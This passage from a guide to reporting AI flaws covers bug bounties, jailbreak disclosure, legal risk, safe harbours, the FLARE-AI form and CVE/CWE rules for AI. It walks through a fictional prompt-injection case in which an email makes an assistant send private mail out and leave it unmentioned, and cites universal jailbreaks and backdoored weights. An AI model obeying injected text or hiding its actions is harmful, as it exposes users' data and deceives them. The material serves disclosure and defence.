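A finder should therefore begin her report with the flaw's effect. "A stranger's email makes the assistant send out private messages" is likely to reach the right team, while "prompt injection in the assistant" could be mistaken for a complaint about content. The wording also matters at Anthropic, where flaws in code are in scope and issues with a model's responses are not, because an injected email involves both. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have all paid bounties for flaws in AI agents but kept quiet about them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*.

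OpenAI's 50 per cent threshold keeps its staff from investigating flukes, but it also excludes attacks that succeed often enough to be useful to a criminal. For example, a criminal could keep sending an email that works on only 6 per cent of attempts. Someone who finds such an attack should still report it, perhaps to the security bounty, but shouldn't expect payment.

Valid reports can go unpaid for other reasons. Microsoft typically doesn't pay for types of flaw that it is already preparing broad defences against. Anthropic has warned that reports of ways to bypass the permission prompt in Claude Code, its programming tool, are likely to be closed as duplicates while it works on a general fix. Microsoft also tells finders to report flaws in OpenAI's models directly to OpenAI, but an outsider testing the email assistant usually can't tell whether the model or the product is at fault.

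### Where jailbreak reports go

Developers pay for some jailbreaks, mainly universal ones, which work across a wide range of harmful requests. OpenAI offers up to $50,000 in a private programme for a universal jailbreak that gets a model to answer the company's set of biosafety questions. Anthropic has a similar programme on HackerOne, and researchers must apply to join it.

Participants in both must sign non-disclosure agreements. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, object that these agreements bar researchers from publishing without the company's consent, even after a fix. It is also unclear whether a participant may warn a second developer whose model has the same weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave work in AI safety research, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, so they have direct experience of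 the system and an interest in changing it.

Barton-Cooper's own case is their most striking evidence. In October 2025 he emailed xAI, now called SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak, with redacted proof that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. One case can't show how often this happens, but it suggests that the company didn't want such reports.

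Researchers outside the bounties have some places to send a jailbreak of this kind, so Barton-Cooper and Gleave go too far when they write that there is nowhere safe. In January 2026 Anthropic had a public form for reporting universal jailbreaks concerning biological threats. It has since announced a draft severity scale and an unpaid HackerOne programme for jailbreaks that get hacking help from its Fable 5 model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave praise that programme because anyone can submit without a non-disclosure agreement, publish after agreeing a date, and tell other developers.

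### Legal risks

In the United States, the main law on computer misuse is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it an offence to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they use permitted access for a bad purpose. On that reading, a customer who types a jailbreak into an ordinary chat window has probably not broken this law, but someone who uses an email to extract messages from a stranger's mailbox may well have.

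Since 2022, the Justice Department has had a policy that federal prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing, and it may not cover research on non-security problems such as bias.

Copyright law poses a less obvious risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress grants exemptions on the advice of the US Copyright Office, and one of them covers good-faith security research. In the 2024 round, researchers sought another exemption for studying bias and other harmful output in generative AI, and the Justice Department's computer crime section supported the request.

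The Copyright Office advised against the exemption, and the Librarian of Congress rejected it in October 2024. The Office accepted that the research was important but concluded that the obstacles researchers described, such as suspended accounts, came from companies' control of their own platforms, and that an exemption from section 1201 wouldn't remove them. The decision did not make AI research illegal, and researchers still have the security exemption, which suits a test of the email assistant better than a study of biased answers. A cleverly worded prompt also probably doesn't circumvent an access control, since the user already has access to the model.

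Researchers who test someone else's system are most likely to get into trouble over the terms of service. A breach is normally a matter of contract, and the vendor's easiest response is to close the researcher's account. The researcher then can't repeat the attack for the vendor's engineers or check whether a fix works.

### Safe harbours

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked developers for a legal promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow the company's disclosure policy, and a technical promise not to suspend their accounts for that testing. Since a researcher's prompts can look like a criminal's, they suggested that independent bodies such as universities could vet researchers beforehand, or that companies could offer a proper appeal against suspension.

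A year later, a larger group returned to the subject in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). The paper lists the lack of legal protection, a weak reporting culture and too few places to send reports among the main obstacles to outside testing. The group's proposals, summarised in Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), include a checklist for evaluators, protections and bounties from developers, and a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass standard reports to everyone affected.

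Companies have since adopted parts of this. Under its May 2026 policy, Anthropic won't take legal action over research if the researcher, "in our sole determination", made a good-faith effort to follow the rules. Unlike the legal promise proposed in 2024, this one leaves the judgment to the company, and the policy makes no promise about accounts. It's unclear whether the policy protects someone testing jailbreaks, which are outside the programme's scope. Barton-Cooper and Gleave see the same problem in other companies' programmes.

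In January 2026, HackerOne introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research, which its clients can adopt alongside its older one for security research. HackerOne's record of Anthropic's previous programme shows the older standard as adopted, but the entries for both standards are blank in the record of the May 2026 policy, perhaps because nobody had filled them in yet. A researcher who intends to rely on either standard should check the programme's current page and save a copy.

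A safe harbour binds only the company that offers it. Even if the model producer promises not to sue, the small company that sells the email assistant still can, and so can a customer whose mail the finder has read. Under OpenAI's safety bounty, anyone testing connections to outside tools must also obey the terms of the companies that run those tools.

### The argument over scope

Security teams generally want a narrow definition of what people may report to them. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) makes the best-known case for a wide one. It proposes letting people report any unexpected behaviour outside a model's stated intent and scope, whether or not an attacker could use it.

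One of their reasons is that serious failures can occur without an attack. Suppose an independent auditor concludes that a model is free of demographic bias, and someone later finds bias against a group the auditor never examined. Members of that group need to know, the developer needs a chance to correct the bias, and the auditor needs to widen its tests. A process limited to confidentiality, integrity and availability does not cover such a finding. Complaints go to journalists, courts or social media instead, where people with money and a large audience have an advantage. Cattell and colleagues cite *The New York Times*, which could afford to sue OpenAI and publicise its evidence when many smaller complainants could not.

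Coordinated Flaw Disclosure is a process meant to keep the vendor from deciding alone on a report, which is a particular concern when nobody else can verify the problem. The developer publishes a model card that states the system's purpose and known limitations. The reporter submits sample inputs and outputs and explains how they conflict with the card. The vendor checks the samples, then decides whether the behaviour is in scope. If it rejects the report, the reporter can appeal to an independent panel, which may look at confidential data from the vendor. Once the vendor accepts a report, it keeps the samples and reruns them on later versions, because a problem fixed in one version can return in the next.

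Cattell and colleagues don't want a report for every mistake. Users expect a spam filter to miss some messages, and even thousands of misses may only call for more training data. But a simple method for getting any message past the filter is worth reporting. Between those extremes, the reporter needs enough fairly chosen samples to show that the errors exceed the ordinary error rate.

One argument for a narrow scope concerns who can fix the problem. A version of Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* from before its AI programme distinguished vulnerabilities, where a loophole needs closing, from abuse risks, which are often inherent in a useful feature. Kotsovinos and Flynn prefer the feedback button for reporting harmful content because it records the user's context and the model version, which the safety staff need for retraining. OpenAI considers flaws outside its listed categories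 only if they lead directly to harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Another concern, which security researchers raised with Longpre and colleagues, is that near-identical reports, each with a slightly different prompt, could flood a reporting system.

These reasons justify sending different reports to different teams, but not limiting researchers to a feedback button. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's button and found no acknowledgement, no way to track a report and nowhere to describe a method rather than a single bad answer. They also dispute that fixing jailbreaks always takes long-term work, because some defences can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks.

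The wide approach also has a weakness, because the developer writes the model card. One of the sample scope statements from Cattell and colleagues says that a language model has no protections and that prompt injections are out of scope. A developer could use such a statement to dismiss most reports. The appeal panel would help only if developers agreed to accept its rulings. A trial at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2024 used model cards, statistical reports and a panel. Longpre and colleagues think it showed that structured outside testing can work on a large scale, but a conference exercise can't show how a developer would treat an unwelcome report outside the event.

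For a company the size of the email assistant's maker, the practical approach is to accept all reports at one address and have someone sort them. The finder then doesn't need to know whether the problem she found is a vulnerability, and the engineers don't have to read every complaint about tone.

### FLARE-AI: the survey

FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI) is an attempt at a single form for all such reports. Longpre and colleagues presented it at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, along with a survey of 12 existing reporting systems. The survey covered two forms from OpenAI, one each from Anthropic and Google, and the systems of coordinators, public databases and a bounty platform. One of the 12, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), is a reporting framework with no public form yet.

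They found five problems:

- Reporting channels are hard to find and understand. Many AI researchers didn't know of OpenAI's and Anthropic's channels, and even fewer knew of the coordinators. Only 3 of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports, 9 provide for public disclosure and 8 coordinate with other organisations.
- Scope is unclear and categories don't match. Some systems take only vulnerabilities, some only incidents and some everything, and each has its own terms for types of harm.
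- The forms collect different information, often without what engineers need. They run from 7 fields on OpenAI's security form to 53 on the one from MITRE ATLAS. Most have no separate field for the model's version or for how the reporter reached it.
- Recipients rarely pass reports on. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share them with competitors, even when the same attack could work on both companies' models.
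- There is little guidance on material that is illegal to possess. The chief example is sexual imagery of children, including synthetic images, where keeping or sending the evidence may itself be a crime. Of the 12 systems, only the AI Incident Database had guidance in its form, although Google directs people to a separate page for illegal content.

The fourth problem, reporting a flaw separately to every affected company, takes finders the most time. Anthropic encourages them to do this. The launch announcement *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that filling in the forms to tell a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

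The survey is a good guide to how the forms differ, but its individual entries are worth checking. Longpre and colleagues looked at most of the forms between July and September 2025. The Anthropic form they describe appears to belong to a programme that Anthropic (2026) closed in May. The survey does not include Microsoft.

They also consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Fourteen were academics, nine worked for AI developers, and most of the organisations were in North America or Europe. Some of the security researchers tried early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had already found. Reporters wanted a short form, while recipients wanted more detail. The sessions also led to smaller changes. The form gained an "unknown" option for people who can't identify the model, and "policy violations" became "potential policy violations" because the original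 label sounded like a confession by the reporter.

### FLARE-AI: the form

The form begins with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The first two answers determine which later questions appear. Someone reporting the email attack would answer no, yes and no, and then see the questions for a vulnerability. Six fields are required, and reporters can fill in up to 30.

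If a reporter answers yes to the third question, the normal process stops. FLARE-AI directs them to the appropriate authorities and doesn't let them submit the material. Child-safety organisations had warned that the form could otherwise end up distributing illegal images. They suggested that reporters send evidence only to specialist bodies, such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the United States or the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain. Testers of image generators should agree on this procedure with a lawyer before they start, because a screenshot taken as proof could be illegal.

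For other flaws, the software turns the answers into a file that people and programs can read. It uses details such as the model's name to suggest recipients, including developers, coordinators and databases. The reporter can accept the suggestions, change them, or download the file and send it herself. By default, FLARE-AI keeps no copy, so an attacker who broke in wouldn't find a store of unfixed flaws.

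Longpre and colleagues describe automatic delivery of reports to dozens of organisations, but the version released on 1 July 2026 was a demonstration. According to Zhu and colleagues, it could deliver reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For the rest, it gave the user a list of recipients and a file to send.

There is little evidence yet of what FLARE-AI has achieved. The published tests were of early versions of the form, and Longpre and colleagues leave for future research whether people report more flaws or recipients sort them faster. Neither they nor Zhu and colleagues say how many reports the public has submitted. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who support the project, wrote in August that it was at an early stage and depended on developers choosing to engage.

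Sending one report to many recipients can also break a vendor's rules. Anthropic's policy allows researchers to report similar vulnerabilities to other companies. But Anthropic asks them not to reveal a vulnerability in its own systems to any third party until they have its written confirmation, and it sets no deadline for giving it. Someone who selected Anthropic, a coordinator and a public database on the same screen could lose the safe harbour. It is safer to send the first report only to the vendor and ask in writing for permission to share it.

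### Coordinators and databases

CERT/CC takes reports through an online platform called VINCE (Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment), which FLARE-AI also connects to. Staff review each report with the AI Security Incident Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. If the report warrants it, they arrange disclosure with affected developers, vendors and integrators, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. They can also assign CVE identifiers.

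Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the AI team, points out that someone who reports a problem in one system doesn't usually check whether other vendors' products share it. A coordinator can, partly because vendors are more willing to discuss unfixed flaws with a neutral body than with each other.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* in January 2025 as a guide to voluntary information sharing for AI developers, providers and the organisations that use their products. It has checklists of what to include when reporting an incident or vulnerability to CISA, and explains what the agency may do with the information. It is written more for companies than for individual finders. The playbook relies on legal protections for information sharing in a 2015 law. Congress let that law lapse in October 2025 and restored it only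 temporarily that November, so a company should check that the protections are in force before sharing anything sensitive.

These are the main routes outside the vendors' own programmes, with the field counts that Longpre and colleagues recorded:

| Route | Main use | Required fields | All fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Coordinating a vulnerability among vendors | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
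| CISA | Security incidents, especially in government and critical infrastructure | 18–20 | 28–45 | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | Sharing attacks on AI systems so that defenders can learn the techniques | 15 | 53 | No |
| 0DIN, from Mozilla | Bounties for AI flaws, with coordination among vendors | 9 | 10 | No |
| AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | A public catalogue of vulnerabilities and failures | 6 | 13–19 | No |
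| AI Incident Database (AIID) | A public record of incidents that have appeared in the news | 7 | 19 | Yes |
| AIAAIC | A public record of incidents and controversies | 9 | 10 | No |

The public databases are mainly for research and for warning others. Longpre and colleagues found no arrangements at AVID, AIID or AIAAIC for coordinating with vendors. An entry there may not reach anyone who can fix the flaw, and attackers may learn about the flaw from it. The finder of the email attack should report it to the vendor first, to CERT/CC if that fails, and to a public database only after a fix or an agreed publication date.

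### A model report for the email assistant

The following fictional report is addressed to the company that sells the assistant. The finder is an ordinary customer who can't see the system prompt.

| Field | Entry | Why the company needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | By emailing a user, a stranger can make the assistant send the user's private mail to an outside address. The user doesn't have to click on anything. | The first reader can see that this is a security matter and not a complaint about content. |
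| Product and version | Email assistant, web version 2.8 | Engineers need to find the right software. |
| Model and version | The help page names the model but no version. Tests ran from 09:10 to 16:40 UTC on 1 December 2026. | The model may change while the product's version number stays the same. With the times, staff can work out which model was running. |
| Access route and location | The company's website, signed in as a customer in the United States | The same model may behave differently through an app or a programming interface, and the location can affect which laws apply. |
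| Settings | Default settings, with permission to read the inbox and send mail. System prompt, filters and temperature unknown. | Permissions determine what an attacker can do. By marking what she doesn't know, the finder stops others from guessing. |
| Steps | Load the 30 attached messages into a test mailbox. Send it the attached email. Make one of the two requests listed below. Check the sent folder, then restore the mailbox and repeat. | Someone else can run the same test from the same starting point. |
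| Expected behaviour | The assistant answers the request and sends nothing. | The company can see which policy the behaviour violates. |
| Attempts and successes | 12 successes in 200 attempts: 11 of 100 for "Summarise my new mail" and 1 of 100 for "What needs a reply today?" A success means that text from the accounts message reached the outside address. | Engineers can work out how many attempts they need, and later whether a fix has lowered the rate. |
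| Evidence | The full hostile email, a log of all 200 attempts with session identifiers, and a recording of one success | Staff can find the same sessions in their own logs, including details the finder couldn't see. |
| Impact | Loss of confidential mail. In all 12 successes, the assistant's answer did not mention the message it had sent. Tests covered only the latest accounts message, in a mailbox the finder owns. | The company can judge the urgency, and knows that no customer's data was involved. |
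| Other products likely affected | Other assistants that use this model to read mail and can send it. None tested. | The model producer or a coordinator can warn other companies. |
| Disclosure | Not public, and not reported elsewhere. The finder proposes to publish in 90 days and asks for consent to inform the model producer. | The company knows how long it has and who else knows. |

A good report on the PDF viewer would also have a summary, a product version, steps, expected behaviour, evidence, impact and a disclosure plan. It would normally have no separate entry for a model, because the version number identifies everything that affects the program's behaviour. It also wouldn't need the hour of each test or how the finder reached the product, because the maker could reproduce the problem by installing version 4.2 and opening the file.

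The count of attempts is the most important addition. Without it, an engineer who receives the hostile email might try the summary request five times, see nothing wrong and close a valid report. At the 11 per cent rate in the finder's tests, an engineer would see nothing wrong in five tries about 56 per cent of the time. The separate figures for the two requests also help, because an engineer who chose the second one would be even more likely to see nothing wrong.

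When a flaw in ordinary software is in a shared library, the report may list other affected products, and someone can usually confirm the list by looking for the library's code in each one. With a language model, the finder can only make an informed guess about which other products are affected. Since some attacks transfer between models, the guess is worth including even if she has tested only one product. She shouldn't test the others without permission from the companies that run them.

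Existing forms leave out some of this information. In the survey, only CERT/CC's and Google's forms had a field for whether the flaw was already public, although recipients told Longpre and colleagues that they needed this to set priorities. FLARE-AI has optional fields for session identifiers and statistical results. On a shorter form, the finder can put the whole table in the description box.

She should send the report first to the company that sells the assistant, which can switch off the sending feature the same day. The model producer needs a copy too, since only it can retrain the model, but its staff may not be able to reproduce an attack that depends on another company's system prompt and tools. If a language model helped her write the report, she should check every line and rerun the attack herself. Under Anthropic's policy, for instance, every submission needs a working demonstration,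 and staff can close false or purely theoretical reports written by AI as "Not Applicable".

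## Deciding whether a finding is a vulnerability and gets a CVE

A company that receives a report about its AI system has to decide whether the finding is a vulnerability and, if so, whether it should have a CVE identifier. Scanners rely on CVE identifiers, and the NVD requires one for every entry. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) points out that when US government rules tell agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, people usually take "known" to mean "in the NVD". Customers can therefore check their systems carefully and still miss a flaw that has no identifier.

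### The thought experiment of 2020

Spring and colleagues, who worked at CERT/CC and its parent institute, asked what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE identifiers. They began with a flaw in an algorithm. CERT/CC had published a note, VU#425163, explaining that an attacker can force errors in any classifier trained by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a model's parameters step by step. The note had CERT/CC's own number but no CVE identifier.

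They checked the flaw against the CVE rules of the time. There was no vendor to confirm it, because nobody owns gradient descent. But a system's acceptable error rate could count as a security policy, which an attacker violates by deliberately supplying inputs that would otherwise be rare. The rules also required a single shared identifier when there was no secure way to use a function, and nobody knew a secure way to train a model by gradient descent. A literal reading of the rules therefore favoured assigning an identifier.

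Several of the authors and CERT/CC's analysts were still reluctant and thought the flaw belonged in CWE, the catalogue of weakness types. They pointed to the lack of an owner and noted that some trained models never receive input from an attacker. Many organisations also have to fix every flaw with a CVE identifier within a set time, and the only known remedy here was to add other layers of defence. The paper makes no final recommendation.

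The other half of the experiment concerned trained models. Xu and colleagues had designed a T-shirt pattern that hid its wearer from two popular programs for detecting people in images, and Spring and colleagues called the imaginary record for it "CVE-tee". A trained model is much more like a product than an algorithm is, because it has a version and can stay in use for years. A record about one model and one attack could also include specific advice, such as switching to infrared cameras, which a printed pattern would not fool.

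But every model available at the time was vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defences, so every released model would have had an open CVE record. Researchers might also have stopped sharing models if they saw a record as a mark against their work. One possible precedent was CVE-2019-8760, a flaw in Face ID that Apple had fixed by "improving Face ID machine learning models".

The experiment could not show how vendors or researchers would react in practice, and its examples predate today's AI assistants. Its most useful finding is that the rules as written allowed identifiers for such flaws, but many of the people who applied them judged differently.

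### The test in the current rules

Version 4.2.0 of the CVE Program's rules, which took effect on 25 August 2026, defines a vulnerability in two parts. The first part covers one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The second part, the CERT definition, is broader and requires only that someone can violate an explicit or implicit security policy. Much of the argument about whether AI findings are vulnerabilities comes from people relying on different parts of the definition.

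The wording of each rule shows how much freedom a CNA has. "Must" is mandatory, "should" is a recommendation and "may" leaves the choice to the CNA. These rules matter most for AI:

| Rule | What it tells a CNA | Use for AI findings |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | Should agree if the supplier decides that its product has a vulnerability | A developer can settle a doubtful case by accepting the report |
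| 4.1.2 | Should not count behaviour that has no security impact | Excludes most wrong or offensive answers |
| 4.1.6 | Should not count the bypass of an inherently imperfect detection technique, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific vulnerability | Excludes many ways around content filters |
| 4.1.7 | Must not count general-purpose malicious code | Excludes malware disguised as a model |
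| 4.1.8 | May count a product that someone has modified to become malicious | Allows an identifier for a model with a backdoor |
| 4.2.3 | Must not decide on the type of technology alone | "It's AI" is not a reason to refuse |
| 4.2.7 | Should assign whether or not a fix exists | The difficulty of retraining a model is not a reason to refuse |
| 4.2.14 | If a product is vulnerable because it uses another product's functionality, must give each product its own identifier where a secure way of using it exists, and a single shared one where none exists | Decides how to count prompt injection across products |
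| 4.4.3 | Should assign if it can't reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort | Favours the finder in close cases |

A CNA should assign a CVE identifier if it has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability, the vulnerability is or will become public, and the product is within the CNA's scope.

The flaw in the email assistant passes this test because it gives a stranger access to private mail, which is a security impact under either half of the definition. Under Rule 4.2.14, the assistant should have its own identifier rather than share one with every product that uses a language model, because there is a secure way to use the model. Nobody can make a model ignore every hostile instruction, but the company could check outgoing addresses or remove the sending feature.

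The assistant runs on the company's servers, and its customers may never see a version number. A CVE record is still possible because it can specify affected dates instead, and the rules provide a tag for products that exist only as hosted services. For example, Amazon's record CVE-2026-136267, published on 25 November 2026, covers a flaw in Kiro Web, a hosted programming tool, and gives the affected versions as 18 May to 30 October 2026. Amazon had already fixed the flaw and told customers that they did not need to do anything.

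### NVIDIA's argument against identifiers for models

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* accepts CVE identifiers for products like the email assistant but opposes them, in almost all cases, for the models inside them. It compares a model to a database behind a badly written website. In a blind SQL injection attack, an attacker extracts secrets one bit at a time by sending the database carefully chosen queries. The database works as designed, and the flaw is in the website that let the queries through.

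NVIDIA applies the same reasoning to each class of attack. If someone copies a model by querying it, the service allowed too many queries or returned too much detail. If a model reveals its training data, the surrounding system should have limited or monitored access. If an altered image or a jailbreak succeeds, the application failed to detect or contain it. If loading a model file runs hidden code, the fault is in the file format or the loading software.

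NVIDIA would ask two questions before giving a model its own identifier. One is whether an attacker can break a security property because the model doesn't perform its "intended inference function". The other is whether the problem is unique to that model, so that an identifier would help users find and fix it. Its answer to both questions is almost always no. The possible exception is deliberate poisoning that puts a reproducible backdoor into a particular set of weights, though NVIDIA thinks checking where files came from would often deal with this better.

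The argument about intended function is weak, because no model could ever fail if its function were only to turn inputs into outputs using its trained parameters. If the function includes what the developer trained the model to do, such as putting a user's request above a stranger's email, then a successful injection is a failure. The CVE definition doesn't depend on how the model's function is defined, since it is based on what the behaviour allows an attacker to do. NVIDIA's summary of CVE policy mentions only confidentiality, integrity and availability, and leaves out the broader half of the definition.

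The rules also don't require a flaw to be unique. Spring and colleagues note that two web browsers with the same kind of memory error get separate identifiers. Models also differ in how easily attackers can manipulate them, as Gray Swan's competition showed. In its record for Kiro Web, Amazon says the attack works in combination with "specific models" and names five examples, including DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5. Customers could use that information when choosing a model.

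NVIDIA makes a stronger argument when it says that an identifier should lead to a remedy. A customer can install a new release of an application but usually can't retrain a model. If all models share a weakness, a separate record for each would add little useful information for customers beyond a single CWE entry. The database comparison is also partly valid, because the application can limit what a hijacked model can do.

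### The CVE AI working group's playbook

The CVE Program's specialists also focus on applications. The program formed an AI working group in August 2024, according to *No CVE, No Problem*, an account by the security company Zafran. The group concluded early on that prompt injections that merely evade detection should generally not get identifiers, while those that lead to a classic security weakness, such as the exposure of personal data, can.

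By October 2025 the group had drafted a playbook for organisations that release products containing AI. According to the minutes of the CVE Board (2025), it covered issues such as prompt injection and unsafe loading of model files, and the group believed most problems arise in applications rather than in models. Board members discussed whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post, and wanted it to distinguish vulnerabilities more precisely from weaknesses and exploits. They also broadly supported a proposal to add case studies to the CVE website.

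The playbook does not seem to have been published by early December 2026. The August 2026 rules don't refer to it, and an April 2026 CWE page cites only a February 2025 CVE Program blog post on assigning identifiers for AI. A CNA should therefore base its decisions on the rules and treat the playbook's position as a sign of how the guidance may change.

### When a model should have its own identifier

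The best argument for model-level identifiers is that many products can use the same model. If its weights contain a backdoor, every company that downloaded them has the same problem, but the others would not learn of it from a record for one company's application. A record for the model can identify the exact file, which readers can then replace.

The argument is weaker when a model is generally susceptible to jailbreaks or altered images, because there is no clean file to switch to and each application exposes the model to attackers differently. Even when a CVE record would help, many companies would struggle to use it. Spring and colleagues found that organisations often don't list models among their assets, and vendors rarely reveal which model a product contains.

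A reasonable working rule is to assign the CVE ID to the application if changing the application would stop the harm, and to the model if the problem would appear in any application using the same weights and replacing the model file would remove it. The CVE rules aren't worded this way, but this rule is consistent with both rule 4.2.14 and NVIDIA's exception for backdoors.

### The CWE entries for AI

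A CVE record must also give the type or cause of the vulnerability, preferably as a CWE entry. In April 2026 the CWE team published CWE's *Weaknesses Related to AI/ML Products*, a list of 17 entries. Four are specific to AI:

- CWE-1039: a system that recognises images, sounds or other complex inputs doesn't properly handle inputs that someone has altered to mislead it.
- CWE-1426: a product doesn't sufficiently check the output of a generative model against its security, content or privacy policy.
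- CWE-1427: a product builds prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to tell user input from the developer's instructions.
- CWE-1434: a product runs a generative model with settings, such as the temperature, that produce too many errors.

The other 13 are ordinary software weaknesses that often appear in AI products. They include CWE-502 (unsafe loading of data) and CWE-250 (running with more privileges than necessary), also called "excessive agency" in CWE.

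CWE-1427, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, is the entry people usually associate with prompt injection, but its guidance limits it to cases where the root cause is how the product builds the prompt. A different entry might be needed for a jailbreak, sensitive information put into a prompt by mistake, or third-party text that the product should not have trusted, "as may occur with indirect prompt injection".

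That last exclusion could cover the attack on the email assistant. The guidance is hard to apply because the same entry also warns that outside sources such as Wikipedia may contain malicious text, and doesn't name the entry to use instead. CWE-1426 fits the assistant well, since its software sent the message without checking it. CWE-250 would also fit if most customers don't need the assistant to send mail. A record can list several causes, so the company could add CWE-1427 for people who search by that number.

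The CWE team acknowledges that it is still hard to separate common attacks on AI from the weaknesses that make them possible. "Prompt injection", for example, describes what an attacker does, but for an engineer fixing the product, it is more useful to know which check was missing. CWE version 5.0, released on 28 October 2026, lets entries refer to phases of AI development, such as training (CWE release notes, 2026). This may help show where a weakness began.

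### How many CVE records concern AI

Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, built a system of several AI agents to sort about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025 into three groups: records not about AI, ordinary vulnerabilities in the AI supply chain, and attacks on AI itself. One part of the system proposes a classification and another criticises it. The system then matched the attacks on AI to the classes in the 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy.

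About 2,000 of the records (1.57 per cent) were relevant to AI. Two-thirds of these, about 1,340 (1.05 per cent of all records), were supply-chain vulnerabilities, which are conventional bugs in software that people use to build or run AI. The other 670 or so (0.52 per cent) were attacks on AI. Records of attacks on AI became more common from 2024, but some classes in NIST's taxonomy remained underrepresented.

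The split supports the view that most AI vulnerabilities with identifiers are in ordinary software. It can't show that models have few flaws, because the assignment rules may have led CNAs to refuse identifiers for flaws in models, and finders may never have asked for them.

Using a language model to classify the records adds another uncertainty, which is large because AI records are so rare. If the model wrongly labelled 0.5 per cent of the ordinary records as attacks on AI, it would add about 630 false positives, nearly as many as the study's total for that group. CVE descriptions are also often only a sentence or two long and may not mention that a product uses AI. Maugeri recommends using the full advisories and more advanced models in future work. His percentages are reliable enough to show that AI records were a small share of the total, but not to compare individual classes of attack.

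Other counts vary because they use different definitions of an AI vulnerability. Expel's *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story* covers more than 1,250 records from 50 AI vendors and finds evidence of exploitation for 4.2 per cent. Counting by vendor includes ordinary bugs in an AI company's products and leaves out bugs in AI features of other companies' products. Fluency Security's *State of AI Vulnerability 2025* criticises another security firm, Wallarm, for reporting more than 400 AI vulnerabilities in 2024 by including almost any problem related to a programming interface. Both counts are the security companies' own.

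In early December 2026, 32 CVE records in a vulnerability database run by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer emergency centre, cited CWE-1427, the entry for prompt injection. The true number of prompt injection records is probably higher, because CNAs can choose other entries or none. The count also includes at least one false match, a record for IBM's operating system IBM i that describes a fault in how the system calls a software library and doesn't mention a language model.

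All these numbers are small compared with the whole catalogue. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reported a total of 48,171 records for 2025 and quoted a forecast of 70,135 for 2026. Part of the expected growth comes from AI tools that find bugs in other software. The CVE Program (2026) held a forum on this in July, where participants complained of duplicate reports, false positives and rising workloads. Statistics on "AI vulnerabilities" may refer to bugs found by AI rather than bugs in AI systems, so it is important to check which kind a source is counting.

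### Case 1: unsafe code in a model file

A researcher finds that a program for running models executes hidden code when it opens a certain file. Many older model files use Python's pickle format, which can contain instructions that run during loading.

If opening what a user expects to be data gives an attacker control of the computer, the flaw should get a CVE identifier, assigned to the loading program. The weakness is CWE-502 (deserialization of untrusted data), and NVIDIA agrees that such flaws belong to the framework. Products that include the same faulty loading code share one identifier, but if each product has misused a library that offers a safe method, each should get its own.

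Under the rules, CNAs should treat a default setting as a vulnerability if it allows direct exploitation, but they may make an exception for defaults that are widely known and consistently well documented. They should not count a risk that exists because the user switched off a protection despite a clear warning. A file made only to deliver malware must not get a CVE identifier, however many people downloaded it.

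### Case 2: the GitLab prompt injection

GitLab is a platform where teams store code and track tasks, called issues. In February 2025 GitLab (2025) published CVE-2024-3303, a flaw that let an attacker extract the contents of a private issue by prompt injection. The flaw affected the enterprise edition from version 16.0, and GitLab fixed it in versions 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2.

GitLab was right to assign a CVE identifier. Users had marked the issue as private, so the attack broke an explicit security policy and caused a loss of confidentiality. The supplier accepted the finding, and other CNAs should respect that decision under rule 4.1.1. Customers who ran GitLab on their own servers also had to install an update, and the rules recommend an identifier when people other than the supplier need to act.

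GitLab could state which releases were safe, so the record doesn't need to settle whether the model or the application was at fault. OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-3303* (2025) shows that GitLab classified the weakness as CWE-1427. GitLab reserved the identifier in April 2024, ten months before publishing the record.

### Case 3: a jailbreak that exposes no data

A customer persuades a chatbot to write instructions that its developer trained it to refuse. The chatbot reveals no private data and takes no action outside the chat.

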